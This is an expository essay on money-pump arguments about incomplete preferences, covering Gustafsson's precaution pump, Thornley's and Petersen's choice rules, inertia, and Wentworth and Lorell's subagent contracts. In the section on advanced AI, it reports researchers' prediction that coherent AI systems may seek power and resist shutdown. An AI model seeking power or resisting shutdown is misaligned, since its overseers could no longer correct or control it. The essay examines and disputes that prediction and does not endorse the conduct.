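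The pump works even if the agent doesn't trust itself to choose rationally after a mistake, because it can't get past offer 1 without choosing irrationally. To reach offer 4, it would have to refuse the album at offer 3, which the precaution principle makes irrational. If it could reach offer 3 without an irrational choice, it would take the album there, and the reasoning above makes it irrational to refuse offer 1 in that case. So it can't reach offer 3 either. If it could rationally reach offer 2 but no further, it would take the egg there at a cost of $2, when it should have accepted the egg at offer 1 for $1. The agent therefore pays at offer 1.

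If small sums of money never give the agent a preference between the options, the exploiter can set up many such pumps in a row and start by asking for a large payment to go away. By the same reasoning, the agent has to pay.

### What the argument assumes

The argument for completeness needs the following assumptions:

- The gap between the egg and the album survives a small cost on either side.
- The agent uses backward induction, at least at the points it can reach without making an irrational choice.
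- Decision-tree separability holds.
- The precaution principle holds, or else the claims from which Gustafsson derives it.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
- Preferences are irrational if some possible situation would force an otherwise rational agent who has them to pay in this way.

A critic could object that a gap might survive a cost on one option but not on the other. Gustafsson, whose definition of a gap guarantees survival on at least one side, argues that whatever makes two options hard to compare should work in both directions. He admits that existing and never having existed may be an exception, since it is hard to see how one could make never having existed slightly worse. He sets this case aside because nobody has to choose between such outcomes for themselves. The assumption that gaps survive on both sides is quite safe for any agent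 whose preferences a set of utility functions represents. The egg beats the album by 4 under u₁, and the album beats the egg by 4 under u₂, so a cost of less than $4 on either side leaves the gap in place. The same holds for any gap that comes from two disagreeing functions, as long as some cost is small enough.

The assumption that no possible situation can force a rational agent into a loss is more doubtful. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational. It compares cyclic preferences with violations of Reflection, a principle that ties an agent's present beliefs to the beliefs it expects to have later. For example, a woman who knows that she will feel fit to drive after a few drinks may pay a friend to look after her car keys. She could have got home safely for free by refusing to drive later, but paying is sensible because she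 expects to choose badly. Gustafsson can answer that he is criticising the agent's preferences, not its decision to pay. The woman can blame the drink for her problem, whereas the owner of the egg has the same preferences and information throughout.

It also matters whether the argument is meant to show that rational agents must have complete preferences or that advanced AI systems will. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay about AI safety, points out that neither conclusion is a theorem, because a money-pump argument needs substantive assumptions that could be false. The mere possibility of a money pump may be enough to show that an agent is irrational. But it gives little reason to predict that the agent's preferences will change if the agent never receives the offers that would exploit it and has no reason to expect them.

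### Why not simply keep the egg?

Many readers will feel that the owner of the egg can easily avoid the problem by refusing all four offers. None of those refusals goes against its preferences. The precaution principle forbids the agent to enter a situation in which it might make itself worse off, even though the agent alone decides what happens there. But if the agent can be careful at offer 4, it seems to have no need to be careful at offer 3.

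Gustafsson considers an agent whose rule is to keep what it owns whenever it has no preference, and who is therefore certain that it will keep the egg at offer 4. Refusing the album at offer 3 then seems harmless, because the agent expects to end up with the egg and does not prefer the album to the egg. Gustafsson replies that his derivation assumes nothing about what the agent believes, so its premises are as plausible for an agent that is certain of its future choice as for one that is not. He suspects people find the conclusion puzzling because they assume it would be irrational for the agent to break its rule at offer 4. That assumption would block the argument, but it contradicts separability.

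This answer is consistent, but one can also run the argument in reverse. If it is clearly reasonable for an agent to refuse the album when it is certain to keep the egg, then at least one premise of the derivation is false. Step 5, like separability, is a plausible candidate. Plausibly, a choice cannot become irrational because of a later event that the agent could not have foreseen. But to derive the precaution principle from this, one has to call the agent's refusal irrational because of something it could do but knows it will not do.

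Gustafsson also gives a more direct argument, which he considers slightly less conclusive. He argues that going on at offer 3 has a possible downside, because the agent may end up with the album at a cost of $1, and no possible upside, because the agent cannot end up with anything it prefers to the album. But the egg has a utility of 10 under u₁ and the album only 6, so going on does have a possible upside by one of the agent's own standards.

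If the agent will toss a fair coin at offer 4, going on from offer 3 has an expected score of 7.5 under u₁ and 5.5 under u₂, compared with 6 and 8 for the album. The agent therefore has no preference between the two, and maximality allows it to go on. This remains true as long as the chance of keeping the egg is more than one in five. The same thing happens at offer 1, even if we grant that the agent would take the album at offer 3. If it will toss a coin at offer 2, going on scores 7 and 5, and paying the dollar scores 9 and 3. So an agent that combines foresight with the expected scores under both functions may pay, but it doesn't have to. The pump is forcing only if we also require the agent to follow the precaution principle.

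### Agents without gaps can lose too

An agent might try to escape these pumps by filling its gaps with the cautious rule that ranks options by their lowest expected value. Agents that follow this rule are often averse to ambiguity, meaning they prefer bets with known chances to bets with unknown ones. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, cite Gustafsson's book and his later paper, *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*, for the case against agents with gaps. Their own argument is about agents with complete preferences.

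An example shows how such an agent can lose. One bet pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. Another pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and the agent has two probability functions, which put the chance of red at 0.2 and 0.8. Judged by its lowest expected value, the bet on heads is worth $50 and the bet on red is worth $20. A $100 bet against red is also worth $20, so the agent prefers betting on heads to betting on or against red.

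Now suppose someone has seen both results and will announce whether they match, where heads matches red and tails matches any other colour. If they match, the coin landed heads if and only if the ball is red, so the chance of heads becomes 0.2 under one function and 0.8 under the other. If they do not match, the coin landed heads if and only if the ball is not red, so the chance becomes 0.8 under the first function and 0.2 under the second. Either announcement lowers the value of the bet on heads from $50 to $20.

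An exploiter can use this drop. The agent owns the bet on heads. It can pay $1 to keep the bet without hearing the announcement, or it can listen and then choose between the bet and $35 in cash. It knows that it will take the cash whatever it hears, so it pays the $1, because the bet minus the fee is worth $49 to it. It could have kept the bet for free by listening and refusing the cash.

Elga and Gustafsson prove a result that does not depend on this rule or on any numerical representation of uncertainty. They assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, both before and after it learns something. They also assume that the agent ignores possibilities its evidence has ruled out, is willing to pay some small amount for whatever it prefers, and foresees its own rational choices. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers betting on the coin to betting on the urn, both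 for and against, is open to a pump. So is an agent with the opposite preference.

Elga and Gustafsson's argument does not need the precaution principle, because the agent strictly prefers paying to what it expects to get otherwise. So filling its gaps with the cautious rule protects an agent from a pump that relies on that contested principle, but exposes it to this one. They acknowledge that a full case for irrationality would also have to show that suitable preferences, such as those insensitive to ambiguity, are safe from pumps, and to answer the many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability.

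### Why the pumps for other axioms need completeness

*Money-Pump Arguments* defends the axioms of expected utility theory in a fixed order. The argument for completeness does not depend on the other axioms, but the argument for transitivity depends on completeness, and the argument for independence depends on completeness and transitivity.

An agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, can violate transitivity either by preferring Z to X or by having a gap between X and Z. The pump for completeness is meant to rule out the gap. Pumps like the dean's can exploit an agent whose preferences form a strict cycle, but some violations involve indifference. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. She cares only about taste, so she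 is indifferent between amounts she cannot tell apart.

Small payments can turn her preferences into a strict cycle. If the cup with three lumps costs a cent, she prefers the free cup with two. If the cup with one lump comes with a cent, she prefers it to the cup with two. If she would pay more than two cents for three lumps rather than one, she also prefers three lumps at a cost of a cent to one lump with a cent added. An exploiter can then charge her for trading around the cycle.

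This works because when she is indifferent between two options, charging even a cent for one makes her prefer the other. If she had preferential gaps instead of indifference, the charge would not create a preference, and there would be no cycle to exploit.

The argument for independence has a similar weakness, because it assumes that preferences are complete. Suppose that an agent prefers the egg to a watch, but does not prefer a coin toss between the egg and a holiday to a coin toss between the watch and the same holiday. If its preferences are complete, it must like the toss for the watch at least as much as the toss for the egg. That conflicts with its preference for the egg over the watch, and an exploiter can try to profit from the conflict. If the agent instead has a gap between the two tosses, it has no ranking of them that conflicts with its preference for the egg.

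The money-pump case for expected utility theory therefore depends heavily on the Precaution Money Pump. If a rational agent may refuse the album at offer 3, pumps still threaten agents with strict cycles, but the arguments for transitivity and independence no longer apply to agents with gaps. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* describes another way gaps can lead to exploitation. It argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys the Never Worse Principle, the principle that an agent should not prefer one option to another that never does worse. It also argues that the pump against intransitive preferences is more serious than the pump against incomplete ones.

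## Which rules of choice prevent the loss, and are they legitimate?

In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the owner of the egg swaps it for the album and then pays $1 to get the egg back. It could avoid this loss by remembering what it gave up. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a policy under which an agent never chooses anything it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down. Since the agent has turned down the free egg, it may not buy the egg back for $1, so it keeps the album. The policy lets the agent either keep the egg from the start or swap it for the album, so it is more lenient than Gustafsson's precaution principle, which forbids the first swap even if the agent would refuse the second.

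The policy also prevents the loss in Hammond's pump. An agent that chooses the branch with the free album has turned down the free egg on the other branch. The policy then forbids it to pay for the egg, so it takes the album.

### Why the policy overrides no preference

Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what it will be offered, and it can use backward induction.

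Suppose the agent can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. If it moves on, the policy forbids B because the agent prefers A to B, which leaves C. The policy would override a preference only if the agent preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer A to C. Both later options would be worse than A, so an agent with foresight would have taken A. Such an agent therefore never reaches a point where the policy and its preferences conflict. The same reasoning extends to longer series of choices.

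If the agent lacks foresight, the policy can forbid every option it has. Suppose the agent swaps the egg for the album, and an unexpected fire destroys the album. It can now buy the egg back for $1 or go home with nothing. Both are worse than the free egg it turned down, so the policy forbids both. A sensible agent would ignore the policy and buy the egg. Thornley can reply that a loss due to ignorance or poor reasoning does not reveal a fault in the agent's preferences, but the policy still needs an exception for surprises.

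The Precaution Money Pump shows another gap in the policy. The agent owns the egg, and the four offers are, in order, the egg for $1, the egg for $2, the album for free, and the album for $1. At offer 4, an agent that follows the policy keeps the egg because it has turned down the free album, so it can safely refuse the album at offer 3. At offer 2, it can't take the egg for $2 because it has turned down the egg for $1. The agent is therefore not forced to pay.

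But at offer 1 the agent has not yet turned anything down. If it expects to take the album at offer 3, it is in effect choosing between the album and the egg at a cost of $1. It has no preference between them, so it may pay. Thornley claims that the policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness, but as worded, the policy does so only if the agent also looks ahead and rejects an option when it could still carry out a plan that leads to something better.

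The discussion of *Why Not Subagents*, an essay on AI and incomplete preferences, describes the Caprice Rule, a similar policy that does look ahead. In its example, an agent has a mushroom pizza, which it can swap for anchovy, and can then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of the others. If it foresees both swaps, it will make at least the first.

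### Dynamic Strong Maximality

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen worked out a rule that requires the agent to look both backward and forward when choosing. The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that agents with preferential gaps follow strictly dominated strategies, meaning that the agents could have followed another strategy they prefer. Petersen set out to disprove this.

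An agent that follows Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, compares whole plans. It first finds the plans that are acceptable given what it can still do. Among these, it may follow any plan that was not strictly worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. In the Precaution Money Pump, it starts with five plans:

| Plan | Result | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept offer 1 | egg at a cost of $1 | 9 | 3 |
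| accept offer 2 | egg at a cost of $2 | 8 | 2 |
| accept offer 3 | album | 6 | 8 |
| accept offer 4 | album at a cost of $1 | 5 | 7 |
| refuse every offer | egg | 10 | 4 |

Refusing every offer is better under both functions than accepting offer 1 or 2, and accepting offer 3 is better than accepting offer 4. The only acceptable plans are to keep the egg and to take the free album. The agent therefore refuses the first two offers and may accept or refuse offer 3. If it refuses, it will have no preference at offer 4 between keeping the egg and paying $1 for the album. It will still keep the egg, because paying for the album was a worse plan from the start than taking it for free.

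The rule also prevents missed gains. Suppose the agent can swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg and a dollar. Keeping the egg scores 10 and 4, and making both swaps scores 11 and 5, so keeping the egg is not acceptable. The agent makes the first swap and may then keep the album or take the egg and the dollar.

We can write the rule more exactly for an agent with transitive preferences that faces no uncertainty. Let F(n) be the set of final outcomes the agent can still reach from a point n, and let n₀ be the starting point. At n, the agent may aim for an outcome x in F(n) if:

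- (a) no y in F(n) is such that y ≻ x; and
- (b) no y in F(n₀) is such that y ≻ x.

Condition (a) is ordinary maximality, and (b) adds the memory. Everything in F(n) is also in F(n₀), so any outcome that meets (b) also meets (a). But Petersen describes (b) as a partial tie-breaker among options that are already acceptable. On that reading, an agent whose mistake has left it with no outcome that meets (b) can fall back on (a). If it treats accidents the same way, it can buy back the egg after the fire.

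The full rule replaces maximality with Richard Bradley's strong maximality, which also removes any option the agent considers exactly as good as one already removed. This extends Petersen's results to agents whose preferences are intransitive but Suzumura consistent, meaning that the agent never strictly prefers Y to X when a chain of weak preferences leads from X to Y.

Bradley proved that, with finitely many alternatives, strong maximality always leaves an agent something to choose if and only if its preferences are Suzumura consistent. Kotaro Suzumura, who introduced the condition in 1976, showed that it holds exactly when some complete and transitive ranking preserves all the agent's strict preferences and indifferences. Transitive preferences always meet this condition, and the two rules agree when preferences are transitive, so a reader who thinks rationality requires transitivity can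 ignore the difference between the rules.

### What the rule protects against

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it. An agent is opportunistic if it also avoids the sure losses and missed gains that its preferences merely permit. Six propositions describe how agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences and precise probabilities fare:

| Proposition | How the agent chooses | Setting | Result |
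|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | myopically, by strong maximality | certainty | no forcing pump works |
| 2 | naively, by Dynamic Strong Maximality | certainty | it can reach all the strongly maximal outcomes and no others |
| 3 | naively, by Dynamic Strong Maximality | uncertainty, with a restriction | its judgements of plans stay consistent over time |
| 4 | by backward induction and strong maximality | certainty | it may still lose or miss a gain |
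| 5 | by backward induction and Dynamic Strong Maximality | certainty | it reaches a strongly maximal outcome |
| 6 | by backward induction and Dynamic Strong Maximality | uncertainty, without the restriction | its judgements of plans stay consistent over time |

A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the last. An exploiter can force such an agent into a loss only if the agent's preferences form a cycle with at least one strict preference, and Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles. Proposition 1 does not conflict with the Precaution Money Pump, because that pump forces a loss only on an agent that looks ahead and follows the precaution principle.

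A naive agent considers all the plans still open to it and starts one that seems acceptable, without predicting whether it will complete the plan. Proposition 2 shows that this is safe under Dynamic Strong Maximality. A plan acceptable at the start stays acceptable for as long as the agent follows it, and any plan acceptable later was acceptable at the start.

Backward induction gives no prediction when the agent will later face a gap. Petersen therefore uses a procedure from Rabinowicz. The agent splits the problem into versions, one for each way it might settle the later choice. It then solves each version and picks the best solution.

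Proposition 4 shows that this procedure isn't enough by itself, because an option can look acceptable in one part of a decision tree but not in the whole tree. After the agent swaps the egg for the album, the album and the egg at a cost of $1 are both acceptable if the agent compares them only with each other. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent also compares them with the free egg, and then the album is still acceptable but the egg at a cost of $1 is not.

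Proposition 3 requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. A coin toss meets this condition, but the condition fails if someone puts money in a box only after predicting what the agent will do when it sees the money. Proposition 6 covers such cases too.

Under uncertainty, however, consistent judgements do not guarantee a good overall plan. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two pairs of prizes the agent can choose from:

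| Toss | Prize | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | painting | 10 | 0 |
| heads | snapshot | 0 | 1 |
| tails | postcard | 1 | 0 |
| tails | family archive | 0 | 10 |

The agent has a gap between the snapshot and the painting if the coin lands heads, and between the postcard and the archive if it lands tails. The plan to take the snapshot on heads and the postcard on tails has an expected score of 0.5 under both u₁ and u₂, while the plan to take the painting on heads and the archive on tails has an expected score of 5 under both. Dynamic Strong Maximality rules out the first plan but permits each of its choices as part of another plan, because the snapshot with the archive is the best plan under u₂ and the painting with the postcard is the best under u₁.

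An agent that reconsiders after the toss can therefore take the snapshot on heads, or the postcard on tails, without contradicting its earlier judgements. It never takes a sure loss, because it does not prefer the other prize in the pair. But it does worse on average by both of its standards. To avoid this, it has to remember the plan it chose and carry it out.

Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, found a similar problem in agents that have complete preferences but do not maximise expected utility. Jaffray treats an agent as a series of selves that can cooperate. If each self promises to make only moves that belong to some undominated strategy, the agent is safe from money pumps. But the selves may pick moves from different undominated strategies, and the resulting combination can be a dominated strategy.

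### Should it matter what the agent gave up?

Suppose two agents with the same preferences each hold the album and can trade it, plus $1, for the egg. Thornley's policy allows the trade for an agent who inherited the album but forbids it for one who gave up the egg to get the album. Decision-tree separability requires us to judge the two agents alike, because they can reach the same outcomes.

*Money-Pump Arguments* defends separability by comparing the lost egg to a sunk cost. The agent can no longer have the egg for free, so the fact that it once could is no reason to refuse the egg now. Gustafsson also argues that, after making both swaps, the agent should regret the first, in which it turned down something it prefers to what it ended up with, but has no reason to regret the second, in which it turned down only the album.

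The comparison with sunk costs is not quite right. Someone who sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket makes a mistake, since she would prefer to leave. The agent with the album does not prefer the egg at a cost of $1, so refusing it is not that kind of mistake. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, argues that a rational analysis of choice with incomplete preferences helps us understand the sunk cost effect. If so, some people who seem to commit the fallacy may instead have gaps in their preferences.

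Gustafsson also criticises resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even where one would have chosen differently without it. Resolute choice is hardest to defend when it requires agents to act against their preferences at the moment of choice, as it may if their preferences are cyclic. An agent with gaps does not need to go that far. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers several milder versions, three of which could help it:

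- The agent could revise its preferences when it adopts a plan, for example by coming to prefer the album to the egg at a cost of $1. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to change its preferences to escape exploitation, the original preferences still seem irrational.
- The agent could care about how it arrives at an outcome, and so dislike paying for an egg that it could have kept for free. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about this for its own sake once the free egg is gone.
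- The agent could follow its plan as long as it does not prefer to abandon it. Gustafsson calls this the Conservative Approach.

The Conservative Approach comes closest to Thornley's policy and Petersen's rule, which leave the agent's preferences as they are. Gustafsson accepts that the approach never makes the agent act against a preference, and that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required the approach. But he sees nothing irrational in abandoning a plan. Suppose the agent plans to refuse every offer in the Precaution Money Pump and has reached offer 4. It never preferred this plan to paying $1 for the album. Its only reason for refusing to pay was that it could get the album for free, and that is no longer possible.

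A defender of the policy can reply that the agent has to settle the choice somehow. Bradley distinguishes the choices that an agent's preferences permit, those they require and those the agent makes. When preferences permit several options, something else has to explain which one the agent takes, such as a convention or the way someone presents the options. Memory can settle the choice without overriding any preference. Unlike a coin toss, it also ensures that the agent doesn't pay for what it could have had for free. Refusing to buy back the egg is worse by one of the agent's standards, since under u₁ the album scores 3 less than the egg bought back for $1. But the album scores 5 more under u₂, so the agent has no overall preference against refusing.

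This reply shows that an agent may follow the policy, but not that it must. A defender of gaps who claims that breaking the policy is irrational has to reject separability and explain why an option that is no longer available should affect what the agent may do. She could answer that rationality governs what agents do over time as well as what they do at each moment.

She could instead treat the policy as a useful habit that the agent may rationally break. This is compatible with separability, but to block Gustafsson's derivation of the precaution principle, she would still have to reject another of its steps. The obvious one to reject is the claim that an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice. Either way, the habit protects the agent's money, but that alone does not prove that the agent's preferences are rational.

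Petersen returned to this conflict in *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. The article starts from the idea that Aumann's doubts about completeness may conflict with the common view that a rational person's choices must be consistent over time, even in everyday decisions where no preferences change.

### Will advanced AI systems have complete preferences?

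Even if rational agents must have complete preferences, it doesn't follow that advanced AI systems will have them. Many AI safety researchers have predicted that these systems will, citing what they call coherence theorems. These theorems supposedly show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. The researchers argue that sufficiently advanced systems will not follow dominated strategies, so we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility. They often add that such systems are likely to seek power and resist being shut down.

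Thornley objects that no such theorem exists. The results that researchers cite establish other things:

- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Leonard Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey show that preferences that satisfy certain axioms have a representation in terms of expected utility. They say nothing about dominated strategies.
- Cox's theorem shows that degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities. It says nothing about preferences.
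- Dutch book arguments show that an agent can be led into bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, or if it updates them in a non-standard way. They do not require its preferences to be complete.
- The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies. It shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

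Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. Omohundro tried to derive expected utility theory from the idea that an agent should have no vulnerabilities, but overlooked completeness. He therefore assumed that an agent whose preferences contain no cycles can rank all its options.

Thornley is right that none of these theorems shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences must follow dominated strategies. Gustafsson's argument, which is not a theorem, does not establish that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, because its premises concern what is rational and a system may avoid losses without satisfying them. An AI system could stick to its plan at offer 4, and so keep its money, even if Gustafsson is right that it has no reason to. Training that penalised such losses could therefore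 produce a system that remembers what it gave up rather than one with complete preferences.

Even so, advanced AI systems may not have gaps in their preferences. Complete and transitive preferences protect a system from these pumps without any extra rule, and developers might find them simpler to build.

The philosopher Adam Bales examined a related argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). According to this argument, an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility to avoid exploitation, so advanced AI systems will act this way. Bales concluded that the argument fails, but that the way it fails helps us understand how to model such systems. An agent could also act as if it maximised expected utility without filling the gaps in its preferences. Wentworth raised this worry about Petersen's rule in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*.

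### The cost in memory and foresight

An agent needs a reliable memory to follow any of these rules. If it forgets that it gave up the egg, it may pay $1 to get it back, and an exploiter who could erase its memory could make it do this repeatedly. But if its preferences are transitive, it can forget any rejected option that is worse than another rejected option, because the better one rules out everything the worse one would.

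The agent also needs to know which of its past refusals still matter. Someone who turned down an excellent job ten years ago should not stay unemployed because every job since has been worse. Thornley's proof does not imply that she should, because she did not know at the time what offers would follow. But in real life, offers rarely come in a fixed list, and the policy does not specify when a new series begins. The problem is less serious if the agent uses past refusals only to break ties. If every job on offer is worse than the one she turned down, she can ignore that refusal.

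Giving up separability also makes planning harder. An agent whose choices satisfy both separability and consistency over time can solve a long problem by working backward from the end, finding the best continuation at each point without considering how it got there. Jaffray points out that this method does not work by itself when choices depend on other parts of the tree. The agent could compare all its complete strategies at the start, but that may take too much computation even for problems of moderate size.

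Most people may lack the required foresight. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment on people whose plans conflicted with their later preferences. Most either ignored the conflict or stuck to their plans, and very few took it into account by predicting their later choices. The experiment was not about preferential gaps, but if people with gaps behave similarly, Petersen's results for naive agents are especially useful. A naive agent has to know what offers lie ahead and remember what it has given up, but it does not have to predict its own choices.

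## Does an agent gain by filling the gaps in its preferences?

An agent can also protect itself from money pumps by keeping what it has until someone offers it something it strictly prefers. It doesn't need to remember what it gave up or predict its own choices. Under this rule, the owner of the Fabergé egg refuses to swap it for the wedding album, so nobody can sell the egg back to the owner for a dollar. If the agent's preferences are transitive, no series of swaps can make it worse off, because it prefers each thing it accepts to what it held before. But the rule can leave the agent stuck with what it has, and some AI safety researchers have argued that such an agent would do better to fill the gaps in its preferences.

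### Keeping what one has

The economist Truman Bewley made this rule part of a theory of choice under uncertainty and called it inertia. Bewley's agent has several probability functions, and it gives up the status quo only for an option with a higher expected utility under all of them. Another economist, Michael Mandler, defended the same behaviour and called it status quo maintenance. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Bewley and Mandler among the writers who deny that rationality requires completeness.

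Inertia makes an agent's choices look intransitive. The agent won't swap the egg for the album, or the album for the egg and a dollar. Taken as signs of preference, these refusals imply that the agent likes the egg at least as much as the album, and the album at least as much as the egg with a dollar. Yet the agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. Mandler argues that such choices do the agent no harm. They may also be common. In *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, Gerasimou (2012) explained both status quo bias and the habit of putting off decisions by people's inability to compare some options.

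The inertia rule gives no advice when there is no status quo. In Hammond's pump, the agent has to choose between two branches before it owns anything, so inertia does not stop it from paying for an item it could have had for free.

The other weakness is that the agent can miss gains. Harvey Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes a consumer whose preferences don't settle whether to make either of two trades, but who prefers making both to making neither. Suppose the consumer has two utilities. The first trade adds 2 to the first utility and takes 1 from the second, and the second trade takes 1 from the first and adds 2 to the second. Together the trades add 1 to each utility. A consumer who considers the trades one at a time and accepts only strict gains will refuse both.

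### A committee whose members hold vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth compared an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee. The agent prefers a mushroom or pepperoni pizza to plain cheese, and a pizza with both toppings to one with just one of them. If it has a mushroom or pepperoni pizza, it won't swap it for the other. A committee of two would behave the same way if one member cared only about pepperoni, the other cared only about mushrooms, and each could veto any change. The economists Nishimura and Ok also recommend modelling the preferences of a committee or a family as incomplete, since its members may disagree.

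Wentworth's comparison holds for any transitive strict preferences over a finite number of options. We can give each option a position along several axes, so that B is higher than A on every axis exactly when the agent prefers B to A. An option's position on each axis is then its utility for one committee member, whom Wentworth calls a subagent. The smallest number of axes needed is called the order dimension of the preferences. For the egg and the album it is two, and u₁ and u₂ can serve as the members' utility functions.

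Wentworth's main example was financial markets. Each trader may maximise a utility function, but the market as a whole need not have one, because what it does depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. Traders never give their wealth away for nothing, so the market keeps whatever distribution it has. Wentworth concluded that a system can be impossible to exploit even if it doesn't maximise any single utility function, and suggested that committees might also be a better model of people.

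Here a gap between two options is a reason for the agent to keep the one it has, whereas maximality allows it to choose either. Much of the later dispute depends on this difference.

### The pizza contract

Four years later, Wentworth withdrew the claim that nothing is wrong with such a system. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who published a version of their debate as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, had argued that the members of the committee would make contracts with one another. Wentworth and David Lorell worked out the argument in *Why Not Subagents*, where they have to share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

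| Person | cheese | mushroom | pepperoni | anchovy | sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David receive three offers to exchange their current pizza for one with a randomly chosen topping, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they never get from one to the other by way of anchovy, because John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni.

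Before the offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract. John promises not to veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair they now have a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

This contract does not always benefit both of them. If pepperoni offers are far more common than mushroom offers, David will often give up an anchovy pizza for pepperoni and rarely get anchovy in place of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by letting chance decide which promises are binding, with the probabilities set so that the pair ends up with anchovy exactly as often as without a contract. The only change is that the pair sometimes gets pepperoni instead of mushroom.

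Suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. We can then calculate how often they end up with each pizza. In the randomised contract, John's promise always binds and David's binds with probability 7/9.

| Final pizza | With vetoes | Contract | Randomised contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
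| anchovy | 16.8% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| pepperoni | 23.2% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
| sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| David's expected utility | 3.024 | 3.056 | 3.072 |
| John's expected utility | 3.024 | 3.104 | 3.072 |

With these offers, both people do better under either contract than under the vetoes. The simple contract favours John, because it makes anchovy a little less likely. The randomised contract moves 4.8 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else.

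### The general claim and its limits

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers some option B to some option A but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. The egg, the egg with a dollar and the album fit this description. They claim that such an agent can always fill its gaps, at random if necessary, in a way that shifts some probability from a worse outcome to a better one and leaves the rest unchanged.

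As in the pizza example, the agent ends up with C more often if it is more willing to swap A for C, and less often if it is more willing to swap C for B. Some combination of the two changes therefore leaves the frequency of C the same while moving probability from A to B. If the preferences contain no such triple, every lack of preference works like indifference, and a utility function can represent the agent's ranking of outcomes. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to commit themselves to a completion of those preferences.

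This would not yet make the agent an expected utility maximiser, because the argument is about rankings of outcomes and leaves open whether the agent satisfies independence. Wentworth and Lorell also present it as an intuitive sketch, and they concede several limits:

- The two people look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This makes sense if someone else sets the agent's preferences in advance, as a designer, evolution or a training process might. Otherwise, the argument has to replace the utility of each pizza with its value once future trades are taken into account.
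- Those values can change as time runs out or new information arrives, so the contract may have to be a policy rather than a fixed ranking.
- If the two people disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although they could then bet with each other.
- If one of the necessary trades will never be offered, filling the gap gains nothing.
- Negotiations can break down.

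Readers raised further cases in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents*. In one, John and David are dying on a desert island and a boat can rescue only one of them, so neither will agree to let the other go. Another reader cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that even rational traders sometimes fail to make a mutually beneficial deal because each has private information. These are good reasons to doubt that every market or committee will come to act like one agent. They count for less when the committee is only a way of describing a single agent, because its members don't hide information from each other and the agent doesn't have to choose which of them survives.

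### Two choices and a coin

Chance strengthens the case for filling gaps, because an agent can then do badly by its own standards without making any choice that looks wrong when it makes it. Suppose an agent has two utilities that it cannot trade off against each other. If a fair coin lands heads, it chooses between (2, 0) and (0, 1), where the first number is the first utility and the second number is the second. If the coin lands tails, it chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 2). It has no preference in either case, so each of the four choices is permissible on its own. Before the toss, the agent has four plans:

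| On heads | On tails | Average |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 1.5) |

The third plan is worse than the second by both standards. The problem is the same as with the painting and the family archive, but the smaller numbers make the cause easier to see. On heads, the third plan gives up two units of the first utility for one of the second. On tails, it gives up two units of the second for one of the first. An agent that trades at such inconsistent rates loses on average in both utilities.

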